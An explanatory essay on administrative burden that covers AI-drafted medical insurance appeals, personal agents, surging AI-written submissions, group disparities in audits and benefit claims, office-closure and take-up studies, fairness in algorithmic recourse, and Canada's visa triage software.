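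### Asking AI to write the appeal

A chatbot can explain Daniel's refusal letter, list the documents he needs and draft the appeal. Kiser and colleagues tested the drafting in *Large Language Models to Help Appeal Denied Radiotherapy Services* (2024). They gave twenty invented patient histories to several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three cancer doctors, who didn't know which model had written each letter, rated most of the letters clear and useful, but all the models were poor at citing real, relevant studies. Those models are now well out of date, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. The researchers didn't send the letters to insurers, so the test doesn't show whether the appeals would have succeeded.

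Evidence about outcomes comes from complaints to the CFPB, the regulator that also handles disputes about credit reports. In *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, Shin, Kim and Shin examined more than a million complaints and found that those probably written with AI were more likely to bring relief. People who use AI may differ in other ways, so the researchers also ran controlled experiments, which suggested that AI helped by making complaints clearer and more persuasive. The finding may not apply to Daniel's appeal, because a persuasive letter is little use if his medical records are missing.

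Companies that sell AI-drafted appeals advertise high success rates. Claimable, for example, has said it wins more than 80 per cent of its cases. That figure comes from the company and has no comparison group, and Medicare Advantage patients won 81 per cent of their appeals in 2024, with or without help. A fair test would offer the tool to a random selection of patients with refused claims, then compare them with the other patients on how many appealed and how many won.

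AI may save less time than it first appears to. Suppose Daniel's appeal takes six hours: one to understand the letter, two to get his records, two to write the appeal, and one to submit it and follow up. If AI cuts the reading and writing to half an hour in total, he still spends three and a half hours. The larger benefit may be that fewer people give up. If 30 of every 1,000 Marketplace patients appealed instead of three, and one in five won, six would win instead of about one.

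Daniel remains responsible for what he sends, so if the chatbot adds physiotherapy that he never had, he has made a false statement to his insurer. He also has to decide whether to show the chatbot his medical records. The federal health privacy law binds his insurer and his hospital, but usually not an app that he chooses himself.

### Personal agents

A personal agent is AI software that can act through a person's accounts. It can sign in to a hospital's website, download records, fill in the insurer's form, send messages and keep track of deadlines. An agent would reduce the time Daniel still spends collecting records and chasing replies. It could also have kept contacting Leyla's former employer about the wrong entry in the wage database, though the employer would still have had to correct the entry.

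Before the agent can start, Daniel must give it access to each account, and he may have to pass an identity check or enter a code from his phone whenever it signs in. Insurers have procedures for letting a relative or a doctor represent a patient, but an agent that uses Daniel's password looks like Daniel to the insurer. If it misses a deadline or accepts a settlement he did not want, he may find the mistake hard to undo. He can reduce that risk by approving every message before the agent sends it, but this uses up some of the time the agent saves him.

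The British government is exploring agents for public services. Webb's *Using administrative burden to assess new feature ideas* explains that the government's AI Studio uses research on administrative burden to generate ideas. The team asks, for instance, how an agent could help people discover a service they didn't know about or feel more in control. Webb describes ideas and experiments under way but reports no results yet. Webb also cites an estimate that people in the UK spend 15 billion hours a year on personal administration, which includes more than dealings with the state. That would be around 280 hours, or seven working weeks, for each adult.

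When a government's records already contain the answer to a question, the government can check them automatically instead of asking people, and no AI agent is needed. An agent is more useful for questions that only the claimant can answer, or for dealing with several organisations that do not share data.

### When submissions cost almost nothing

The effort of writing used to limit how many submissions institutions received. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gathers signs that this limit is disappearing. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and the trade press linked the surge to AI. A large archive of scientific papers now accepts only two submissions a month from each person. Reviewers are using AI too, and by one estimate it wrote 21 per cent of the reviews for a leading machine-learning conference in 2026.

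Naito calculates the load on reviewers as the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one needs. If that load grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers once postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito therefore argues that limits on submissions achieve more in the long run than hiring, because they slow the growth of the load.

Requiring more effort used to be another way to limit the number of appeals. The appeal form on Reddit's r/pics discouraged most abusive users by requiring written answers. An AI agent could complete that form in seconds, whether for a spammer or for someone with a good case.

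Naito looks for a burden that software cannot take over. In the paper's example, anyone who submits something unusually long or complex, or exceeds a personal allowance, has to wait at an office that checks their identity at the beginning and the end. The wait grows with the estimated work for reviewers. With a base time of two hours, a submission scoring eight times the threshold would require 16 hours, possibly over several visits. If a program wrote 100,000 such submissions, somebody would still have to wait in person for each one.

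Naito presents this only as proof that such a system is possible and does not recommend it as it stands. Waiting is harder for people who are disabled, live far from an office or live in poor countries, while rich applicants can pay others to wait for them. Exemptions and remote checks would reduce this unfairness but not remove it. The benefit is also uncertain, because nobody has tried the system and Naito's simulation uses assumed figures. In the simulation, the full system, which includes a limit on submissions, typically delayed overload three years longer than strengthening review alone. It lost most of that advantage if applicants learned to evade the complexity score within about six years.

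The paper is about patents, lawsuits and scientific papers, and its method would suit patients badly. It estimates the work a submission needs from features that a computer can count, such as length and number of references, but in medical appeals the sickest patient may have the longest file. Naito accepts that urgent cases need a separate route and that limits are much harder to justify where people have a right to be heard. An American insurer could not simply adopt a monthly allowance, because the law lets a patient appeal each refusal and sets a deadline for the answer. If the insurer received far more appeals, it would have to hire reviewers, refuse fewer claims, or use AI to read the appeals and draft the replies.

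### If both sides automate

An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim saves money if the patient does not appeal. Let X be the value of the claim, a the share of patients who appeal, r the share of appeals that succeed and h the insurer's cost of handling an appeal. Its average gain from a wrongful refusal is then

G = X × (1 − a × r) − a × h

The example below uses a $500 claim. The appeal and success rates in the first row come from the Marketplace figures, and everything else is invented.

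| Situation | Appeal rate | Success rate | Cost per appeal | Insurer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few patients appeal | 0.3% | 37% | $100 | $499 |
| AI helps most patients to appeal | 80% | 80% | $100 | $100 |
| The insurer automates its replies | 80% | 80% | $5 | $176 |
| Automated replies also reject more appeals | 80% | 40% | $5 | $336 |

Patients gain a great deal if AI helps them appeal and the insurer still examines each case properly. The insurer can recover much of its loss by spending less on each reply, and more of it by rejecting valid appeals. The formula shows only how little a mistake costs the insurer when few people object, not that insurers refuse claims on purpose.

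External review constrains insurers because the patient's agent can take a rejected appeal to a reviewer the insurer does not control. Insurers generally pay for these reviews, so if each one cost $500 and agents requested one after every lost appeal, the gain in the last row would fall from $336 to $96, before counting the cases the insurer lost. But the reviewers are medical experts with limited time, so a sudden rise in cases could produce the overload that Naito describes.

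Patients without an agent might end up worse off than before if insurers came to expect longer and better-documented appeals. Early evidence on who uses AI is somewhat reassuring. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had helped to write about 18 per cent of the text in financial complaints by late 2024. The share was slightly higher in less educated areas (19.9 per cent) than in more educated ones (17.4 per cent). But these figures are averages for whole areas, and the people who used AI in less educated areas may have been the better educated residents.

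The two sides could also automate many exchanges that serve little purpose. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers fully approved more than nine in ten prior authorisation requests, all of which doctors had to prepare. Massachusetts collected detailed figures from its insurers and then banned prior authorisation for a range of in-network treatments, some of which insurers had nearly always approved. KFF lists physical therapy and scans for cancer patients among them.

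## Why the same task costs some groups more

An AI agent could write most of Daniel's appeal, but he would still need the right papers, access to his accounts and enough concentration to check the draft. Somebody who is ill, has just moved or reads little English may find all of this harder. The formula for expected work, W = p × n × t, helps separate the reasons. An organisation may flag members of a group more often, which raises p, the chance that it asks them to act. If their documents fit its categories less well, they need more rounds (n), and each round may take them longer (t). If the fallback route is harder to reach, more of them give up, which raises q in the formula for expected loss, p × q × L.

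The table starts from the same invented benefits agency as the earlier examples, whose claimants each lose $1,200 if they give up.

| | p | n | t | q | Hours per claimant | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 20% | 2 | 1 | 25% | 0.4 | $60 |
| Flagged more often | 40% | 2 | 1 | 25% | 0.8 | $120 |
| Documents fit less well | 20% | 3 | 1 | 25% | 0.6 | $60 |
| Each round takes longer | 20% | 2 | 1.5 | 25% | 0.6 | $60 |
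| Fallback harder to reach | 20% | 2 | 1 | 40% | 0.4 | $96 |
| All four | 40% | 3 | 1.5 | 40% | 1.8 | $192 |

No single change more than doubles the hours or the expected loss, but together the changes multiply the hours by 4.5 and the expected loss by 3.2. The real effect could be larger, because a person who faces a third round has another chance to give up.

### Who gets flagged

American tax audits are an example of a task that some groups are more likely to face than others. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, so researchers at Stanford University estimated it from names and locations. Moynihan reports in *How to think about race and administrative burdens* that they found the IRS audited Black taxpayers much more often than others, mainly because it concentrated on people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit. Even among those claimants, Black people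 could face two to three times the audit rate of others in equivalent situations.

Mistakes could be more common in one group, so the gap does not prove that the extra audits were unjustified. But Moynihan points out that auditing low earners is a poor way to catch the biggest tax cheats or raise the most money. The IRS audited them because of political pressure and because such audits are easy. After the research, which followed an order by President Biden on racial equity, the IRS promised to revise its algorithms. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

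In *Racialized Burdens*, Ray, Herd and Moynihan offer a general theory of such gaps, which they attribute to learning, compliance and psychological costs that reinforce racial inequality. They argue that these burdens combine control over resources with ideas about racial groups, and that rules which never mention race can hide the resulting inequality. In their view, such burdens appear once open discrimination becomes illegal or unacceptable. Their evidence consists of examples from American immigration, voting and social policy.

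Tax audits fit the theory in one respect, because the IRS treated racial groups unequally without knowing anyone's race. But poverty alone would produce some of the same pattern, since Black families are more likely to have incomes low enough to claim the earned income tax credit. A racial gap in burdens is therefore not enough to show that ideas about race caused it. Studies of the people who make and apply the rules are more useful for testing that.

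In Denmark, Moynihan and two colleagues sent school officials requests from invented families with typically Danish or typically Muslim names. Officials answered the Danish names more often, and were less friendly and asked more questions when the name was Muslim. Each extra question gives a family more work. Because the families were invented, real differences between them could not explain the result. In the United States, Coffey, Newby and Smith found that counties with more Black residents were less likely to receive waivers from food-stamp requirements, especially in states under Republican control. That is weaker evidence, because the counties may differ in other ways. Moynihan and Simon Haeder also asked more than 4,000 Americans which burdens they would accept in Medicaid and food stamps. Prompting them to think about race made little difference, but white respondents who scored high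 on racial resentment were much more willing to impose burdens.

Burdens can decrease overall while becoming more unequal. Herd and Moynihan (2023), in *Fewer Burdens but Greater Inequality*, trace this pattern in the United States to three changes. The growth of programmes such as Medicaid gave states more control, which widened differences between places and between racial groups. Benefits paid through the tax system burdened poor people more than rich people, as did the growing reliance on private companies to deliver services. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Experiencing Administrative Burdens* (2025) cites research that links work requirements to lower food-stamp enrolment among Black and Hispanic adults than among white adults.

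### Papers and lives that fit no category

A group may need more rounds than others to pass the same checks. Chudnovsky and Peeters (2021) studied how exclusion from Argentina's national identity document affects access to the Universal Child Allowance. The allowance's rules are the same for parents with and without the document, but those without it have to deal with two offices instead of one. If the document takes three rounds and the allowance two, a parent without the document needs five rounds, while a parent who has it needs two. If she can't get the document, she can't get the allowance either, and the benefits office's records may show only that she never applied.

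Sometimes a person's documents are in order but their circumstances don't fit the system's categories. One Finnish participant in group discussions held by Palukka and colleagues was registered as an unemployed jobseeker but was unfit for work. The system had no category for that combination, and nobody at Kela, Finland's social insurance agency, could say what to do next. Volunteering made matters worse by raising doubts about whether the participant was really unfit. The participant had applied for a permanent disability pension four or five times.

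Social assistance decisions could in principle last six months, but another participant had to apply every month because other benefits kept affecting the entitlement. Each application required bank statements, although Kela can already consult the national income register. A third participant withdrew cash before going out for a hamburger so that the restaurant would not appear on the statement. Indra in Rotterdam did similar legibility work when she paid her rent early, but the Finnish participant was eligible either way and withdrew the cash out of shame.

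### Time, money and concentration

One participant in the Finnish study had no laptop, internet connection or money, and travelled five kilometres to a library to use a computer. Walking there and back would add about two hours to an application that takes one hour at home. A person who made this trip every month would spend 36 hours a year on applications, compared with 12 for somebody applying from home. If each decision lasted six months, the person using the library would spend six hours a year.

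The same participant's ability to function varied greatly from day to day. Christensen and colleagues treat this kind of difference as a matter of human capital, the personal resources people bring to a task. They stress executive functioning, which includes planning, paying attention and getting started. Illness can impair it, and so can scarcity, because worrying about money takes up attention. Rydén and de Andrade draw on this work in *The Hidden Costs of Digital Self-Service* (2023) to argue that burdens multiply as lives become more complicated. People who have more forms to complete than others often have less attention to give them.

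Scarcity is partly temporary, so this explanation need not imply that claimants are less capable. Somebody who manages a household budget well may miss a deadline in the week when the electricity company threatens to disconnect her. Agencies can make the problem worse by stopping a payment while they wait for documents, which leaves the claimant poorer and more distracted just when they are asking her to do more.

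The Finnish study had 35 participants, aged 28 to 55, and Rydén and de Andrade did only 24 interviews and 24 observations in Norwegian and Brazilian welfare offices. Samples of this size are good for discovering problems but poor at measuring how common they are. If a problem affects 5 per cent of claimants, a random sample of 35 has about an 83 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But if seven of the 35 reported a problem, the true share could plausibly be anything from about 10 to 36 per cent. Neither sample was random, and people in a group discussion influence one another. The studies establish that a jobseeker can fall between categories, and how it happens, but they cannot show how much longer people with mental illness spend on a claim than others do.

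### How far digital skills explain it

Governments often respond to these problems by teaching people to use computers. Palukka and colleagues found that only a few older participants mentioned difficulty with digital tools. Participants complained more about obscure rules, repeated applications and having no one to talk to. *From Design To Distress* (Heggertveit and Hofmann, 2026) examined an online service for financial assistance in Norway, using material collected from citizens and officials between 2021 and 2025. It concluded that office routines, the design of the service and dealings between people created burdens, sometimes on purpose and sometimes by accident, in addition to those caused by people's limited skills and technical faults.

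Researchers in Finland also interviewed designers, programmers, civil servants and politicians involved in building such services. Tampere University's *Digital skills won't save us if the problems stem from infrastructures* reports that these experts saw online employment services mainly as administrative tools for replacing costly meetings and collecting data. Jobseekers describe their abilities by ticking boxes that may not fit them, and software then recommends jobs. Even some of the developers struggled to explain how the software chose those jobs. The experts also acknowledged that some migrants could hardly use the services without help, and that people without online banking credentials might not be able to log in at all.

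The Nordic studies show that better digital skills would not solve all of these problems. Even a computer programmer could not log in without Finnish banking credentials, and one who was unemployed but unfit for work would find no category to choose. Training could still help people who forget passwords or cannot attach a document, and earlier research cited by Palukka and colleagues found that many people with mental illness lack such skills. The participants in Palukka and colleagues' own study may have been unusually capable, because they came from a centre that trains former patients to support others, but one of them described feeling stupid for not understanding digital services.

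### The people who help

People who cannot manage an online claim often get someone else to do it. At the Norwegian offices that Rydén and de Andrade observed, staff directed visitors to self-service computers. When no staff were free, visitors asked other clients, the security guards and the researcher observing them for help. Many said that relatives or friends usually did their online business. The researchers chose their Norwegian interviewees from people sent to these computers, so the sample probably overstates how often visitors need help, but it still shows whom they turn to.

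In Brazil, the social security agency restricted office visits in 2019 and forced nearly all applicants to use the telephone, the website or an app. One person told researchers that it took 20 calls to book an appointment. Outside one office, a broker offered help as charity, then explained that successful claimants had to pay a tithe to the church. Those claimants paid for help with the system out of a benefit meant for people in need.

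Dutch libraries offer more organised help. *Fostering the Socially and Ecologically Sustainable Digitalisation of Welfare States* (Saikkonen and Choroszewicz, 2025) introduces a study by Rebergen and colleagues of librarians who help people with online services. The librarians could help with a computer but had no training in welfare rules. Visitors with complicated problems left frustrated, and the librarians were distressed that they could not do more. Another study in the same collection, by Smit and colleagues, found that Dutch people with low literacy often rely on trusted relatives and neighbours.

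Help from relatives and neighbours makes the burden harder to measure, because surveys usually ask claimants about their own time. If a daughter spends two hours on her mother's application, the mother may report five minutes. The people least able to apply could therefore appear to have the lightest burden. Helpers also need access to private information. A claimant who gives a neighbour her banking password so that he can log in for her may not realise that it also opens her savings account. People without trustworthy relatives have to do the work alone, pay a broker or give up, so two people with the same income can face different burdens.

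### When the local office closes

Public offices are a more reliable fallback, as long as they stay open. In the United States, local Social Security offices help people apply for disability benefits but do not decide who is disabled. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) used 118 office closures to measure the effect of this help. They compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later, before and after each closure. The timing of the closures was effectively random, so the areas that had not yet lost an office show roughly what would have happened without a closure.

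After the closures, applications fell by 10 per cent and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16 per cent. The average postcode area had 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards every three months. If the drop in awards came entirely from people who no longer applied, about 79 per cent of the missing applications would have succeeded, compared with about half of all applications before the closures. The closures thus discouraged a disproportionate number of people who qualified. The effects were largest among people with little education, low earnings and moderately severe conditions.

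The extra effort looks modest. The nearest open office was about ten minutes further away by car, or 37 minutes by public transport. Walk-in waits rose by 4.8 minutes and processing times by 3.4 days. Deshpande and Li attribute only 4 per cent of the fall in applications to the longer drive. Crowding at the remaining offices accounted for 54 per cent, perhaps because it also slows telephone service, and other difficulties of switching offices accounted for the rest. Applicants who gave up behaved as if an hour of their time were worth $100, five times the figure Sunstein uses. Few of them earned close to $100 an hour. They may have found the process far more unpleasant than its length suggests, or underestimated their chance of getting benefits.

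### Effort as a filter

Some economists have argued that this sort of effort can be useful. In a 1982 article, Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser reasoned that people who can earn more lose more by queuing and filling in forms. Suppose that a benefit worth $300 requires ten hours of waiting. Somebody who could earn $50 an hour would lose $500 by waiting and so would not apply, while somebody who could earn $10 an hour would lose only $100 and would apply. The government can then direct money to poorer people without knowing what each applicant could earn. The time spent waiting is wasted, but society may still gain if the benefit reaches the right people.

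The argument depends on the task taking everyone the same amount of time. Suppose the government replaces the queue with a difficult form that takes the high earner four hours and the low earner 40. Applying now costs the high earner $200 and the low earner $400, so only the high earner applies. Deshpande and Li show that the original economic model gives this opposite result if the task takes mental effort and is harder for people with less ability. Behavioural economists reach a similar conclusion by arguing that scarcity may leave poor people with less attention for the form.

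Field evidence supports both sides. In Indonesia, Alatas and colleagues replaced automatic enrolment in a welfare programme with a requirement to apply in person (described in Deshpande and Li). Richer households were more likely to drop out, as Nichols and Zeckhauser would predict.

In *Take-Up and Targeting* (2019), Finkelstein and Notowidigdo tested what happens when applying for food stamps takes less effort. They chose about 30,000 people aged 60 and over in Pennsylvania who received Medicaid but not food stamps, and so probably qualified for them. A random third received a letter telling them they probably qualified, with the state's telephone number. Another third received almost the same letter with the number of a charity, whose staff filled in the application and helped to collect documents. The last third received nothing.

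| | No letter | Letter | Letter and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled within nine months | 6% | 11% | 18% |
| Cost per additional person enrolled | – | about $20 | about $60 |

These costs imply that the help enrolled about 700 more people than letters alone would have, at about $89 per extra person, which is small compared with an average benefit of about $1,500 a year. But the people who enrolled because of the letters or the help were less poor and less ill than those who enrolled without them, and were more likely to be white and to speak English as their main language. The old process had apparently kept out less needy people more often, again as Nichols and Zeckhauser would have expected.

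About 70 per cent of the people sent a letter never called, and they seemed needier than those who did. Some may not open their post. The experiment therefore shows who responds to letters and telephone help, but not who would gain from a home visit or automatic enrolment. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo also found signs that people, especially the neediest, underestimated what they would gain by applying. This finding fits the behavioural theory, although the pattern of who responded fits the older one.

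The Pennsylvania and Social Security results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured success differently. Deshpande and Li looked mainly at the share of applicants who qualified, which fell when offices closed. In Pennsylvania, about 75 per cent of applications succeeded in all three groups. By that measure, the letters and the help did no harm, and the new recipients were entitled to food stamps even if others needed them more. The studies also concern different people. Closing an office takes help from people who may already have decided to apply for a complicated benefit, while a letter prompts people who might not have considered applying for a simpler one.

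The results also depend on who is considered to deserve benefits. Under the government's own disability standard, Deshpande and Li estimate that the closures cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved, a net loss of $1.2 billion. If only the most severely disabled people deserved benefits, the closures would be a net gain. But that would be an argument for changing the standard openly, because closing offices also turns away people who meet the stricter standard, depending partly on how well they can fill in a form.

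### Equal costs, unequal burdens

Computer scientists study a related problem called algorithmic recourse, the changes a person must make to reverse an unfavourable decision. Someone refused a loan by software might be told to earn $500 more a month or to stay in the same job for two more years. Unlike an appeal, which asks the lender to correct its decision, recourse requires the applicant to change her circumstances.

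Many researchers call recourse fair if it takes refused people in each group the same effort on average. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, object that this ignores how many people in each group the software refuses. In their example, the software refuses 100 people in one group and 1,000 in another of the same size. The average effort per refused person can be the same in both groups even though ten times as many people in the second have to make that effort.

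The problem is worse when the refusals are mistakes. The table below uses invented figures for two groups of qualified applicants, who should not have to change anything.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refused by mistake | 50 | 200 |
| Hours of work per refused person | 10 | 10 |
| Hours per qualified applicant | 0.5 | 2 |

Refused applicants spend ten hours in each group, so checking only them would not reveal the disparity. Barrainkua and colleagues use a measure called social burden, which multiplies the average cost of recourse for wrongly refused people by the share of qualified people whom the software refuses. For Group B, that is 10 × 0.2, or two hours. This is the same formula as the one for expected work, with the false rejection rate as p and the whole cost of recourse in place of n × t.

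Closing the gap between groups is not always an improvement. If the lender wrongly refused another 150 people in Group A, both groups would have a burden of two hours, and nobody would be better off. Barrainkua and colleagues therefore look at the burden on the worst-off group as well as the gap. They also propose a training method called MISOB. It first trains a model in the usual way and calculates how much effort recourse would take for each qualified person the model refuses. It then retrains the model several times, giving more weight to the people who would need the most effort, so that the model learns to stop refusing them.

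In a test on Adult, a set of American census records that researchers often use, MISOB reduced the burden on the worst-off racial group from 4.56 to 3.01 with one common way of generating advice, while the gap between groups grew from 0.03 to 0.85. Every group's burden fell, but a regulator who looked only at the gap would have preferred the original model. Accuracy stayed at about 81 or 82 per cent. The burden figures measure the mathematical distance between a person's old and new data, not the hours needed to make the change. A small change in the data, such as a slightly longer spell in one job, may be easy for an accountant and nearly impossible for a seasonal worker.

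The experiment also shows that measuring results by race or gender alone can hide how poorly a model performs for some people. The ordinary model recognised 32 per cent of qualified people in the worst-off gender and 27 per cent in the worst-off racial group, but only 20 per cent in the worst-off combination of race and gender. Part of this is arithmetic, since a group's average can never be worse than that of its worst subgroup. But it means a model can look tolerable for women and for a racial minority separately while failing women from that minority.

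Studying combinations of characteristics requires many more people. Two genders, five racial groups and whether someone has a disability make 20 combinations. A study of 4,000 people would average 200 in each, so an observed error rate of 10 per cent would have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. The rarer combinations would have far fewer people and wider margins. Researchers can partly make up for this by recruiting more people from small groups, or by interviewing them about what goes wrong.

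### Guessing at Canada's visa rules

Recourse works only if someone tells people what to change. Canada's immigration department uses software to sort overseas applications for temporary resident visas, including tourist visas, by complexity. The software can confirm that a routine applicant is eligible, but only an officer can refuse an application. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the department's published assessment of the system with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

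The assessment describes the software as easy to interpret, and an outside review praises the software's use of a decision tree, a series of simple rules that a person can follow. But applicants don't see the rules, and officers aren't shown them either, to keep the software's reasoning from influencing their decisions. Only nine of the assessment's 65 questions about risk call for a detailed written answer. The assessment rates the effect on people's rights and freedoms as little or none.

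On Reddit, visa applicants try to work out the rules from one another's results. One wrote that an officer had refused a friend a visa for a four-hour layover, partly for lack of money, and asked whether the C$1,500 the friend had declared could really be too little. Others advised applicants to show that they owned property, include a letter from their employer and avoid any hint that they wanted to stay. Some asked whether having an American visa would speed up an application, or whether a family should apply together. Others compared waiting times, because the official estimates were averages and of little use in their own cases. A pregnant woman who needed her parents' support before the birth was trying to decide whether they should apply again after a refusal.

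This shared knowledge saves some people more time than others. Das and colleagues point out that somebody with an ordinary case can find many similar ones, while somebody with unusual circumstances gets less useful advice. The software probably widens this gap, because it speeds up routine applications. The advice may also be wrong. If applicants start presenting themselves to fit a rumour, officers may have to check more documents, which would slow everyone down.

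The researchers collected about 3,200 posts from five communities, but only about 5 per cent were in the groups of posts that dealt directly with temporary visas. People who get a visa without trouble have little reason to post, and deleted posts were missing. The study therefore does not show how many applicants are confused or whether any of their theories are correct. Some of the confusion also came from officers rather than the software, because officers made the refusals and wrote the vague letters. But the study does show that people affected by a system can be left guessing how it works even when its owner can easily explain it.

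### Groups that the records leave out

The Canadian assessment refers to tests for gender bias, but Das and colleagues note that it contains little about nationality or wealth, which applicants worry about most. Outsiders cannot check the gender results because many of the documents behind the tests are not public.

American tax records and credit reports also omit race, and estimating it from names or neighbourhoods puts some people in the wrong group. If these errors are unrelated to who faces an audit, they make the measured gap smaller than the real one. Disability is even harder to study because, as Deshpande and Li explain, the American government collects data on it only through benefit applications. Its records therefore cannot identify disabled people who found the application too difficult to start.

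Collecting more data carries risks, as the Dutch tax service showed when it used nationality to predict who would make mistakes. MISOB avoids part of this problem because it can be trained without data on race or gender, but checking whether it has worked still requires that data. An agency could survey a random sample of people about race, disability and language, and let only independent researchers link the answers to its decisions. Officials who handle claims would never see the answers. The sample would have to include people who had abandoned a claim or never made one, so it could not come only from the agency's list of claimants.
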